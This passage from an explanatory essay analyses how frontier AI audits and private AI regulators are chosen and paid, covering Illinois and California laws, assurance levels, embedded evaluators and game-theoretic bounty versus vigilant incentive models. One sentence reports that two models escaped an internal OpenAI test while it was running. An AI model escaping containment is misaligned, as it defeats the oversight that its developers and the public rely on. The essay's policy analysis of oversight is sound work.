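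The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, backchecks or accuracy pay. Accuracy pay began a year after the rest, and reported pollution at the new-system plants then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. This suggests accuracy pay had its own effect, but something else could have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on each other. Without backchecks, an auditor could keep a higher fee and still invent readings, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients if auditors were not assigned.

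The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They warn that it might have worked less well over a longer period, for example if the colleges had begun colluding with the auditors.

### Who chooses the auditor under current AI rules

Illinois' SB 315 is the only AI law in the United States that requires an outside audit, according to DLA Piper (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also says that New York does not require one, which makes the earlier press report of a single audit there look doubtful. Once the Illinois requirement is in force, a developer that newly grows large enough to qualify has 90 days before it applies, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

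The Illinois auditor must have suitable experience and receive all necessary materials, but must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. Carahsoft, a technology vendor, writes that the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to the state. This makes it harder to hide a bad result, but a developer could still sound out several firms before choosing one. The audit covers compliance with the law's requirements for safety frameworks, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, so a developer with an undemanding framework would have an easier audit.

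Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a broader shift from asking companies to document how they manage risks to asking them to show that their processes work. It compares the Illinois audits to those under the EU's Digital Services Act. A federal law could eventually replace the Illinois audits. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois must identify federal requirements at least substantially equivalent to its own, including on audits. One draft bill in Congress would have the federal government license the auditors, but DLA Piper notes that large developers would still hire them.

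California's SB 813 makes audits voluntary and does not require developers to show auditors anything. According to the text on GovBuddy, the auditors, called independent verification organisations, may charge developers market rates as long as payment does not depend on the results. The Government Operations Agency will designate these organisations and must develop procedures for suspending or removing them for reasons such as conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor cybersecurity.

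AB 1405 applies to a wider group of auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law must first join a public registry. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from reviewing their own work and bars their staff from negotiating for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version would also have banned staff from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, but the final law does not. An auditor who hopes to join the developer soon after the audit could therefore still be lenient.

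The registry has some useful features. The public can report misconduct, auditors may not retaliate against employees who report it, and the state can remove an auditor after giving it a chance to correct or contest the problem. Each audit report must describe any serious gaps in the auditor's access. But the auditor gives this report to the developer, and the law does not require the developer to publish it. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead, and the Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. The state agency estimated that a 2025 version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations (2025).

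Under the voluntary White House accord, no authority can remove the auditor a company has chosen or compel the company to open its files.

| Rule | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who can remove the auditor | Guaranteed access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Developer, by hiring another the next year | All necessary materials |
| California SB 813 | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer, at market rates | State agency can end the designation | None |
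| California AB 1405 | Whoever commissions the audit | Usually the developer | State agency can remove it from the registry | None, but the report must describe gaps |
| White House accord | Developer | Developer | Developer | None that anyone can enforce |

All four let the developer choose its auditor and pay it directly, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. The conflict-of-interest rules cover shareholdings, job offers and similar connections, but they do not remove the auditor's interest in being hired again.

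### The argument over SB 813

The first version of SB 813, in April 2025, would have given developers much more reason to seek certification. According to the law firm Pillsbury, private bodies chosen by the Attorney General would have certified AI models, and a certified developer could have used its certification as an affirmative defence in some lawsuits. An affirmative defence can defeat a claim even if the facts alleged against the defendant are true. This safe harbour (legal protection for a firm that meets a stated condition) would have given a developer facing $200 million in claims a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

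The enacted law removed this protection. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer can show the audit to the court, and the person suing can argue that the auditor was careless or saw too little. A favourable audit still has some legal value, so developers still have an incentive to shop for one, though a weaker one.

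Fathom, an organisation that promotes this kind of independent verification, sponsored the bill. AI safety groups supported it and technology trade associations opposed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026). Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, argued that outside experts could set high standards and adapt them quickly as the technology changes. After the signing, his office said that California was acting because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investor, supported SB 813 and AB 1405 as complementary.

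TechNet objected in Illinois that such audits require subjective judgements, and this objection applies even more to SB 813. An Illinois auditor mainly compares a developer's conduct with written requirements, while a Californian verification organisation is supposed to assess the risks themselves. Clearer standards would help. The June 2026 version of the bill would have set up a commission to write a minimum standard and an advanced one, but the final law drops it. Each organisation applying for designation proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the agency judges them against criteria it has yet to write. Unless those criteria are fairly specific, developers will be able to shop among methods as well as auditors.

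The law is also open to the opposite criticism, that it requires too little. A developer with something to hide does not have to hire an auditor. Supporters can reply that insurers and business customers may start to insist on audits, and that California needs competent auditors before it can make audits compulsory.

### How much an audit can prove

One auditor might spend a week testing the public version of a model, while another spends months reading internal records and interviewing staff. Both can call the result an independent audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to tell such audits apart. The levels describe how much the auditor verified rather than took on trust, so a high level does not mean the developer is safe.

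| Level | What the audit involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit of particular systems that relies heavily on information from the developer | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More access to non-public information, less reliance on the developer's statements, and a review of risks across the company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
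| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and a still wider examination of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous verification that can rule out significant deception by the developer | Not yet feasible |

If a developer leaves a dangerous model off the list it gives the auditor, an AAL-1 audit could be accurate about every other model and still miss that one. An AAL-2 auditor might notice that the company's computing records include training that doesn't correspond to any listed model. Only an AAL-4 auditor could rule out that the company had falsified those records too. The public therefore needs to know the audit's level as well as its verdict, and a law that only requires an "independent audit" doesn't specify the level.

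Brundage and colleagues also want each audit's conclusions to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for example after a major update. To protect auditors' independence, they recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that prevent auditor shopping, and waiting periods for staff moving either way between developers and auditors. They call for urgent work on alternatives to having the developer pay. Several contributors work for organisations that audit AI or might do so, such as Apollo Research and METR, which would benefit from more demand for audits. The proposal does openly acknowledge the limits of what such organisations can offer today.

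### Evaluators inside the company

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory third-party testing of the most powerful models and compared the regulation he wanted to the FAA's. An accompanying Anthropic framework, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would let an evaluator see the unredacted risk report and the developer's most capable models, and question the company. The evaluator would publish its own review, including any disagreement with the developer's main conclusions. It could criticise how the company treated it, and would face few restrictions on what it published beyond keeping confidential information secret. These terms are better than those California's laws guarantee, but the developer would still hire the evaluator.

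On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, who work inside a company over a long period instead of visiting for a single audit. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would match this. Both companies have since agreed to hire external auditors under the White House accord, but that is a separate commitment, and those auditors could spend far less time inside the company. It is less clear how far either company has got with embedding evaluators.

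Embedding is useful mainly because it lets the evaluator see how staff use a model before release. An evaluator embedded at OpenAI in July might have seen the internal test from which two models escaped while the test was still running. But people who work beside a developer's staff every day may come to share their view of the risks. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Boeing employees who approved designs for the FAA were fully embedded, since they worked for the company whose designs they were approving.

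Embedded evaluators would therefore need protection that those employees lacked. An outside body could pay them and move them between companies every two or three years. They should also be able to take concerns straight to the regulator without the developer's permission. If Anthropic or OpenAI can end the arrangement whenever it likes, evaluators have to weigh each critical report against the risk of losing all future access.

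### Few auditors and few clients

Brundage and colleagues say their plan depends partly on auditor capacity growing quickly. Audits require expertise in model testing, computer security and corporate governance, which few organisations have in-house, so Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia. Many of the people who best understand frontier models have worked for the companies they would be auditing, so waiting periods that protect independence also reduce the number of available auditors. As a compromise, AB 1405 bars people for 12 months only if they had a significant role in the work being audited.

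Because there are few developers, there is less auditing to do, but auditors depend more on each client. Suppose an auditor has n clients that will each bring in the same future profit, and one of them wants a false pass. If the auditor refuses, it loses that client and keeps n − 1. If it agrees, it keeps all n unless the false report is exposed, in which case it loses them all. If the probability of exposure is x, an auditor that lies expects to keep n(1 − x) clients, so honesty is more profitable only if x is greater than 1/n.

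| Clients | Chance of exposure needed to make honesty pay |
|---|---|
| 2 | More than 50% |
| 5 | More than 20% |
| 20 | More than 5% |

A large accounting firm with hundreds of clients has much more to lose from a scandal than a specialist whose only clients are two AI developers. This is a reason to let big firms into the market, although they may know less about AI. However, Duflo and colleagues point out that even very concentrated audit markets in the United States have produced unreliable reports. Comparing what firms stand to lose also leaves out professional pride, which keeps many auditors honest when they would earn more by lying.

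Auditors that take no fees can still depend on developers. METR has said it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has used free access and computing credits from them. If a non-profit publishes a harsh report, the developer might delay or refuse its access to the next model. Guaranteed access, as in Illinois, reduces this dependence only if the auditor can enforce it quickly, because a dispute over what counts as "necessary" could easily last longer than the audit.

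A regulator could adapt the Gujarat system to these conditions. It could charge each covered developer a fee, pay approved auditors from the pooled fees, and assign them at random, excluding any with a conflict of interest. Learning how a frontier developer works takes time, so an assignment might last three years instead of one, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for complex businesses. The approved list could be short, because random assignment stops a developer from choosing the most lenient auditor even if only three are qualified.

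Suppose the rules cover five developers, each developer's annual audit costs $5 million, and a public laboratory spends another $1 million per developer repeating a random fifth of the auditor's tests. The system would cost $30 million a year, or $6 million per developer, which is 1.2% of revenue for a company that has just passed the $500 million threshold. The regulator would need to fix the fee in advance so that a developer could not reduce it by disputing the findings.

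Backchecks would be the hardest part to transfer to AI audits. A second team can measure the same chimney with the same instrument, and a laboratory could repeat a test on a stored copy of a model. But two competent auditors may honestly disagree about whether a developer's managers take warnings seriously, and no measurement can settle the question. Accuracy pay should therefore apply only to tests that someone can repeat. Unlike a bounty for catching violations, it should reward agreement with the second result whether that result is good or bad for the developer. If it makes up too much of the fee, auditors will neglect everything else, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. For the parts that depend on judgement, a second auditor could review the evidence and publish any disagreement, though this would take more time from the few people qualified to do the work.

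## Paying private regulators: bounties and vigilant incentives

Pooled fees and random assignment make auditors less dependent on developers, but an auditor still can't order a developer to do anything. A private regulator could, and it would also decide how much to spend on skilled staff and good tests. That decision would depend on how it earned its money.

### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes that governments set the outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and that licensed private regulators work out how to achieve them. Every company that builds or uses the technology would have to buy a regulator's services, but it could choose which regulator to use and switch later. The regulator could demand data, impose technical requirements and collect fines. Regulators would compete on price and efficiency. They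 should not compete on leniency, because each would have to show the government that its methods achieve the required outcomes to get and keep its licence.

Clark and Hadfield mainly want to attract money and engineers to regulation. They point out that Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the budget of the US National Science Foundation was about $6 billion. If regulation were a business, a safety team could leave an AI company, turn its research into tools and sell them to the whole industry. The government would then oversee perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand companies.

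A later version, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), addresses two gaps. Legislatures lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI. If they leave the details to industry standards bodies, people whom voters cannot remove decide how much risk the public should bear. Hadfield and Clark also hope that one private regulator could hold licences from many governments, each with its own targets. They don't expect the approach to work everywhere. Clark had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic by then, so he has worked for two of the companies that such a scheme would cover.

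A government can measure the rate of car accidents because cars crash often. AI disasters are too rare for that, so a regulator whose clients have caused none in five years may be either excellent or lucky.

Clark and Hadfield blame much of the failure of credit ratings on weak public oversight. In 1973, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began to base some capital requirements on ratings from recognised agencies, but it did not supervise the agencies. A 2006 law then barred it from regulating how they calculate their ratings. The SEC could hardly make a believable threat to withdraw an agency's recognition, because so many financial rules had come to rely on the ratings. A threat to revoke a private AI regulator's licence would be similarly weak if its clients had no other regulator to switch to.

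Medical device auditing is a more hopeful example. Five countries accept a single audit of a manufacturer by an approved private organisation, and officials sit in on some audits to check the auditors. Between January 2017 and August 2018, the number of participating manufacturers rose from 222 to 2,711, and by the end of that period 14 organisations were offering audits. Clark and Hadfield thought it was too early to tell whether the audits worked. Governments still write the standards, so the organisations compete to check compliance but don't invent new ways to regulate.

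American states have so far taken up only part of the idea. Connecticut will let a state department approve up to five verification organisations in a pilot, and their certificates will help companies in court without fully protecting them, according to LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Virginia is studying a similar scheme. LawAI objects that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them, as they do under California's SB 813.

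### Why developers race

In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Bova, Di Stefano and Han examine how a government should pay private regulators. They start from a 2020 model of an AI race by Han and other researchers. Two developers compete for a prize worth 100 for each period a careful race takes. Safety work costs 1 per period. A developer that skips it works 1.5 times as fast but has a 60% chance of losing the prize to a disaster. The table gives a developer's average payoff per period.

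| Oversight | Developer's choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or a regulator that never detects anything | Safe | 49 | −1 |
| | Unsafe | 60 | 30 |
| A regulator that detects 60% of unsafe developers | Safe | 49 | 39 |
| | Unsafe | 44 | 25 |

Without effective oversight, a developer does better by skipping safety work whatever its rival does. Its payoff is 60 instead of 49 if the rival does the work, and 30 instead of −1 if the rival skips it. Both developers therefore skip it and get 30 each, although they would have got 49 each if both had done it.

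A good regulator changes this by slowing any unsafe developer it catches to half the normal safe speed. An unsafe developer facing a safe rival then has a 40% chance of escaping detection, which contributes 0.4 × 60 = 24 to its expected payoff. It has a 60% chance of being caught, after which it wins the race one time in three, and this adds 0.6 × 100/3 = 20. The total of 44 is less than the 49 it would get by working safely.

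The same reasoning shows when a race needs a regulator. Let p be the probability of no disaster and s the speed advantage from skipping safety, and ignore the small cost of safety work. Two safe developers share a prize of 100 per period, while two unsafe ones share 100ps, so they do better together by being safe if p < 1/s. But without a regulator they may not end up safe. When both outcomes are possible, developers who copy successful rivals tend to settle on the choice that earns more against a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Being safe earns 50 against a safe rival and 0 against an unsafe one, while being unsafe earns 100ps and 50ps. Developers therefore tend to settle on safety only if p < 1/(3s).

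When p is between 1/(3s) and 1/s, society wants safety but competition does not produce it. Bova and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone. In the example, the zone runs from 0.22 to 0.67 and p is 0.4, so the race is inside it. In terms of risk, society wants safety when the chance of disaster is above 33%, but competition produces it only above 78%.

The paper and its journal version both print the two conditions with a "greater than" sign. This appears to be a mistake, because it would mean that developers become more careful as disasters become less likely. The printed payoffs also seem to omit the speed advantage when an unsafe developer beats a safe one. The table above includes it because the published limits of the zone can't be derived without it.

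### Two ways to pay for vigilance

In the full model, each private regulator first chooses whether to be high or low quality. A high-quality regulator spends 1 unit more than a low-quality one and detects 60% of unsafe developers, while a low-quality regulator detects none. Developers see this choice and then choose to be always safe, always unsafe, or safe only under a high-quality regulator. The government cannot see quality, so a flat payment to every regulator would not encourage any of them to invest in quality.

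Bova and colleagues compare two ways to pay regulators based on results. A bounty incentive pays the regulator only when it catches an unsafe developer. A vigilant incentive pays the regulator unless the government finds that it missed an unsafe developer. Both are worth 1.2 for each developer overseen. The table shows what regulators earn.

| Developers' behaviour | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
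|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under a bounty, a high-quality regulator facing unsafe developers earns 0.6 × 1.2 − 1 = −0.28. Under a vigilant incentive, it keeps the payment with probability 0.6² = 0.36 and earns 0.36 × 1.2 − 1 = −0.57. The probability is presumably squared because two developers race under one regulator, which has to catch both to keep the payment.

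The last row determines the outcome. As the race showed, a developer in the dilemma zone gains by being careful under a good regulator and careless under a bad one. A high-quality regulator therefore catches nobody, earns no bounties and loses the 1 it spent on quality, while a low-quality regulator breaks even. Regulators can foresee this, so they choose low quality and developers race unsafely. With a vigilant incentive, a high-quality regulator keeps its payment because there are no unsafe developers to miss, and it earns 0.2, while a low-quality one misses every unsafe developer and earns 0.

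A larger bounty helps only for a while. Suppose the government raises it to 2 when all developers are unsafe. A high-quality regulator now earns 0.6 × 2 − 1 = 0.2, more than the 0 it would earn without investing, so regulators start to invest. Developers who see that their regulator is high-quality then become safe. The regulator's payoff falls to −1, so it stops investing, and its developers become unsafe again. Raising the bounty to 20 would increase the regulator's initial profit but wouldn't prevent this reversal, because a regulator with no violations to catch collects no bounty.

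The minimum vigilant payment follows from the same row. Let k be the extra cost of quality, q the detection rate of a low-quality regulator and g the payment. High quality pays if g − k > gq², which means

g > k/(1 − q²).

With k = 1 and q = 0, the payment only needs to exceed 1. If low-quality regulators could detect half of unsafe developers, the payment would need to exceed 1.33, and the public would gain less from the improvement.

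Bova and colleagues simulate 50 regulators and 50 developers who learn by trial and error. Occasionally one of them tries something new, and the others tend to copy whoever is doing better. Under the bounty, regulators in the dilemma zone end up low-quality and developers stay unsafe. The vigilant incentive makes high quality common but not universal, partly because once developers are safe out of habit, a low-quality regulator earns 1.2 and a high-quality one only 0.2 (first row of the table). Regulators then become complacent, and some developers eventually discover that they can be unsafe without being caught.

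### What the journal version adds

The published paper, *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024), keeps the payoffs but calls private regulators "auditors" and bounties "adversarial" incentives. It also tests more variations. In one, high-quality auditing collapses when the government pays 20% of the money as a bounty and the rest as a vigilant incentive, but survives when the bounty share is 10%.

This result depends on the size of the payment, so it is not strong evidence against all use of bounties. If the total payment is 1.2, a 20% bounty leaves a vigilant part of 0.96, which doesn't cover the cost of 1, but a 10% bounty leaves 1.08, which does. If the government paid 1.5 in total, a 20% bounty would leave 1.2. A mixture can therefore work if the vigilant part covers the cost by itself, and the bounty would give regulators some reason to keep looking when developers are unsafe.

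Another variation raises the vigilant payment to 2. According to Bova, regulators then invest in quality even if developers are always unsafe. This doesn't follow from the payoff table, in which a high-quality regulator would earn 0.36 × 2 − 1 = −0.28. For the claim to hold, the payment would have to exceed 2.78. It would also hold if the regulator kept its payment 60% of the time instead of 36%, so the simulation may have used a different formula from the printed one. This discrepancy doesn't affect the main comparison, in which developers adapt to the regulator.

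Bova also considers penalties for auditors whose clients cause a disaster. A large enough penalty removes low-quality auditing at all but the lowest levels of risk. However, even careful auditors can miss something, and they may leave the market if they expect to be fined for honest mistakes. The same worry applies to the vigilant incentive, since few investors would back a company that one missed violation could ruin.

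Bounties have other problems that the payoffs don't capture. A regulator that can't find a real violation may exaggerate a small one, and it may also alienate the safety staff inside developers, whose help it needs. Bova warns that a reputation system can act as a hidden bounty if auditors win future contracts mainly by exposing scandals. The accuracy payments in the Gujarat experiment did not have this problem.

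### How strict is too strict

Regulators can also slow developers down when the danger is too small to justify it, which Bova and colleagues call over-regulation. The amount of over-regulation depends largely on the detection rate. The next table is calculated from the race's payoffs with a speed advantage of 1.5, again ignoring the cost of safety work. In this model, safe development is better for society when the risk of disaster is above 33%.

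| Detection rate | Risk above which developers choose safety |
|---|---|
| 0% | 78% |
| 30% | 66% |
| 50% | 52% |
| 60% | 41% |
| 70% | 22% |

A rate of about 60% brings developers' behaviour close to what society wants, as Bova and colleagues also found. At 70%, developers would be careful even when the risk was 25%, which counts as a loss in the model.

In the model, slowing down a project with a one in four chance of disaster can count as over-regulation, though few people would call it that. This is because the model's "society" consists only of the developers, who lose only the prize in a disaster. If skipping safety work made them four times as fast, this society would accept a risk of up to 75%. If a disaster also did harm to other people worth ten times the prize, the acceptable risk would fall to 75%/(1 + 10), or about 7%. When Bova and colleagues added harm to outsiders, they found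 that over-regulation stopped being an important concern once the harm was large. In that case, they consider higher payments and detection rates justified.

The comparison with direct government regulation depends on the same definition. The public regulator has the same 60% detection rate but is assumed to always maintain high quality. It deters all unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone, which the private market does not. But it also keeps catching and slowing developers when the risk is low, and the loss is much greater than under private regulators paid by vigilant incentives. When developers are unsafe whatever the regulator does, private regulators earn more by giving up on quality, so they stop slowing developers down. In the model this is an advantage, because developers only ignore a good regulator when the risk is low.

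Outside the model, a developer might ignore a good regulator because the prize is enormous and most of the harm would fall on strangers. Private regulators would give up then too, when the public most needed them. The comparison also treats the public regulator as unable to adjust. In practice, a legislature could tell it to leave low-risk models alone, which would greatly reduce the losses from over-regulation. Bova and colleagues see private regulators as a complement to a government regulator, since somebody has to discover what the private ones miss.

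### How a reward for catching offenders can increase offences

In the standard inspection game, where the inspector and the inspected party move at the same time, doubling the inspector's reward for detecting a violation halved the violation rate. But if the inspector moves first and commits to an inspection rate, the same change can increase violations.

In the earlier example with the $1.5 billion fine, an inspection detects half of violations, and developers comply if the inspection rate is just over 6.7% and violate if it is just under. Suppose a private regulator chooses the rate, pays $2 million per inspection, receives a bounty for each violation it catches and loses $1 million in reputation for each one it misses. If all developers violate, it catches 3.3% of them and misses the other 96.7%. The regulator's average payoff per release, in millions of dollars, is as follows.

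| Bounty | Rate just over 6.7%, all comply | Rate just under 6.7%, all violate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.13 | −0.43 |
| 40 | −0.13 | 0.23 |

The regulator prefers to deter violations when the bounty is $20 million, but at $40 million it announces a slightly lower inspection rate and collects bounties on the violations that follow. The switch happens at about $29 million, where the violation rate jumps from zero to 100%. The regulator doesn't have to invent offences or take bribes, and it carries out almost as many inspections as before. The authority in the machine unlearning study did something similar to collect more fines.

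The government can prevent this by setting the inspection rate itself or by making each missed violation cost the regulator more. At $5 million per miss, the bounty would have to exceed $145 million before the regulator preferred violations. A vigilant incentive has a similar effect, because the regulator loses money when violations go undetected.

### Who can see quality

The case for vigilant incentives depends heavily on developers being able to see how good their regulator is. Suppose they can't, and each regulator oversees one developer. Let x be the share of developers that are unsafe. Under a bounty g, a high-quality regulator earns 0.6gx − 1 and a low-quality one earns 0. Under a vigilant incentive, a high-quality regulator earns g(1 − 0.4x) − 1 and a low-quality one earns g(1 − x). In both cases the high-quality regulator earns 0.6gx − 1 more, so the two payments give regulators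 the same incentive to invest in quality.

Bounties and vigilant incentives then both leave some developers unsafe, because a regulator invests in detection only if there are violations to find. The regulator is indifferent to investing when x = 1/(0.6g), where x is the share of unsafe developers and g is the payment. A payment of 2 leaves 83% of developers unsafe, and a payment of 20 leaves 8%. At that point the bounty would be far cheaper than the vigilant incentive, since the government would pay it only for detected violations.

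Developers can probably see part of a regulator's quality, such as how many engineers it sends, which records it asks for and whether it tests an unrestricted version of the model. They know less about its secret test questions. But the government could also see much of what developers see if it asked for staff lists and testing plans, and it could then pay for some of the quality directly. Bova acknowledges that this becomes more likely when good evaluation is very expensive. A licence could require regulators to publish their staffing, methods and past accuracy, which would help the government and strengthen the deterrent that makes vigilant incentives work. Inspection dates and test questions would still have to stay secret.

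### Finding what the regulator missed

A vigilant incentive also requires the government to discover misses, which it always does in the payoff table. If it discovers only a fraction m of them, a low-quality regulator facing adaptive developers keeps g(1 − m) on average, while a high-quality one earns g − 1. High quality is therefore more profitable only if g exceeds 1/m. In the next table, quality costs $5 million per developer.

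| Chance that the government discovers a miss | Smallest payment per developer |
|---|---|
| 100% | $5 million |
| 50% | $10 million |
| 10% | $50 million |
| 1% | $500 million |

If the government waits for disasters to find out which regulators failed, m may well be 1% or less, which would make the scheme far too expensive. The government can raise m by running backchecks, protecting whistleblowers and investigating smaller incidents. Holding the payment back for several years would also help, since evidence of bad practice often comes out late.

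The threat of losing a licence can replace part of the payment. If the licence is worth $40 million in future profits and the government discovers 10% of misses, the smallest payment falls from $50 million to $10 million. But the government has to be willing to revoke the licence, and it wasn't with the credit rating agencies. It also needs to judge misses fairly. If it wrongly blames good regulators 5% of the time, the payment in the 10% row doubles from $50 million to $100 million, because the payment then depends less on whether the regulator did good work.

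A government that could find everything private regulators miss could probably regulate developers without them. Vigilant incentives are more useful when the government can examine a few cases thoroughly but lacks the staff to watch every developer. It would still need enough experts of its own to repeat difficult tests, and would have to compete with developers and private regulators to hire them.

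### Collusion and small numbers

Neither version of the paper models collusion, but the payoffs in the race show how tempting it could be. A developer facing a safe rival earns 60 without effective oversight and 49 by working safely, so a lax regulator is worth 11 to it. A high-quality regulator earns only 0.2 more than a low-quality one. If the two sets of payoffs are in the same units, the developer could offer the regulator 1 for overlooking unsafe work and both would gain. The vigilant payment would have to exceed 12 instead of 1 to outbid the developer. The offer could be a consulting contract or the prospect of a well-paid job rather than a bribe.

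The model also matches developers with regulators, while developers in Clark and Hadfield's market choose their own. A developer would prefer a lax regulator for itself and a strict one for its rival. Clark and Hadfield expect competing regulators to expose one another's cheating, and Bova and colleagues think that a company would struggle to collude with many regulators. Both arguments are weaker if a developer needs only one regulator's approval. The government could assign regulators at random, as in Gujarat, but regulators would then have less reason to keep their prices down, so the government would also have to set their fees.

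There may also be too few developers to support a market for private regulators. Clark and Hadfield say that two or three companies could hardly support several competing regulators, each of which needs multiple clients and a real risk of losing them. When Bova reduced the number of developers in the simulation from 50 to 10, vigilant incentives became less effective because developers' behaviour was more erratic. Reducing the number of auditors to 10 made no difference, but the model leaves out competition between auditors, which a small number would probably affect. Only five to ten American firms are at the frontier, so even the simulation with 10 developers may overstate how well the incentives would work.

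Evidence from outside this model is scarce. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) cites the result but studies competition between two kinds of AI system, holding the regulator and the audit method fixed. Nobody has paid real AI regulators under either the bounty or the vigilant scheme. A government could start with a laboratory experiment in which participants play regulators and developers. The experiment would vary whether developers can see the regulator's quality and how often the experimenter discovers a miss. The government could then try vigilant payments on a small part of auditors' fees, for tests that a public laboratory can repeat, before letting any private body approve a release.

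## Getting developers to look for problems and report them

A government that pays private regulators to be vigilant still has to find out what they missed, and the developer's own staff are the most likely to know. Governments can require developers to report what they know, as California, New York and the EU do for serious incidents. But what a developer knows depends partly on how hard it looks for problems, and it may look less hard if it has to report whatever it finds.

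### When it pays not to know

Suppose a test costs a developer $1 million and has a 20% chance of finding a hazard in its model. Finding the hazard is worth $15 million to the developer, which can then fix it before customers suffer. With no duty to disclose, the developer gains 0.2 × 15 − 1 = $2 million on average by testing, so it runs the test.

Now suppose the law makes the developer disclose any hazard it finds, and disclosure costs it $100 million in lawsuits, delays and lost customers. The expected value of the test is now 0.2 × (15 − 100) − 1 = −$18 million, while skipping the test is worth 0. The developer will test again only if disclosure costs less than $10 million, because 0.2 × (15 − D) must be greater than 1, where D is the cost of disclosure in millions of dollars. Avoiding knowledge because it would bring a duty or a liability is called wilful ignorance. Here it means that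 the public doesn't hear about the hazard and nobody fixes it.

The developer could also run the test and hide the result. The table shows the developer's average payoff, in millions of dollars, for different expected penalties per hidden finding.

| Expected penalty for hiding a finding | Test and report | Test and hide | Don't test | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −18 | 2 | 0 | Test and hide |
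| 5 | −18 | 1 | 0 | Test and hide |
| 20 | −18 | −2 | 0 | Don't test |
| 150 | −18 | −28 | 0 | Don't test |

This developer won't report faults, however large the penalty for hiding them. It hides the faults it finds until the expected penalty passes 10, and then it stops looking for them. Not looking is probably worse for safety than hiding, because a developer that hides a fault has usually also fixed it.

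The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell analysed this trade-off in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). If firms already have the information, mandatory disclosure is better, because customers can use it. But firms gather more information when they are allowed to keep bad news to themselves, which can make voluntary disclosure better overall. Under strict liability, however, a firm pays for the harm its product causes whether or not it was careless. It therefore saves nothing by staying ignorant, and the two disclosure rules work equally well.

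In the example, the developer would resume testing and reporting if an undiscovered hazard cost it more than a further $90 million in damages, because 0.2 × 90 = 18. Strict liability works less well for AI disasters because a developer can't pay more in damages than it has, and victims of a cyberattack may be unable to prove which model was used.

Developers can't stop testing altogether, because they need tests to build products that work. They are most likely to drop tests that mainly produce bad news, such as a search for dangerous abilities that no customer has asked for.

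### Lighter penalties for those who come forward

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that a regulator can charge firms less for violations they report themselves without weakening deterrence. Suppose a regulator investigates one firm in ten, always finds any violation and fines the firm $100 million. A violator then pays $10 million on average. If the regulator charges $9.9 million to firms that report themselves, a violator pays slightly less on average by reporting, and breaking the rule still costs almost as much as before.

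If 20 of 100 firms violate the rule, the regulator's ten investigations find two of them on average. With the lower charge, all 20 report. That leaves 80 firms, so the regulator needs only eight investigations to keep investigating one in ten. A charge of $5 million would also get firms to report, but it would halve the cost of breaking the rule. At $15 million, no firm would report.

A discount on the fine would do little to encourage reporting under the American state laws. California could waive at most $1 million, while the disclosure in the first example costs the developer $100 million, nearly all of it in lawsuits and lost business. The state can reduce the cost of disclosure more by keeping reports confidential, at least until the developer has fixed the fault. California already exempts incident reports from its public records law.

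Unlike Kaplow and Shavell's violators, who know what they have done, a developer may have to search for its violations. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico studied this problem in a 2000 article on environmental self-auditing, where firms check their own compliance. Cutting the fine for every violation a firm finds encourages it to look, but gives it less reason to prevent violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico would make the fine depend on how hard the firm looked. If the regulator can't observe that, it can consider how the violation came to light, whether the firm disclosed it and what the firm did to correct it.

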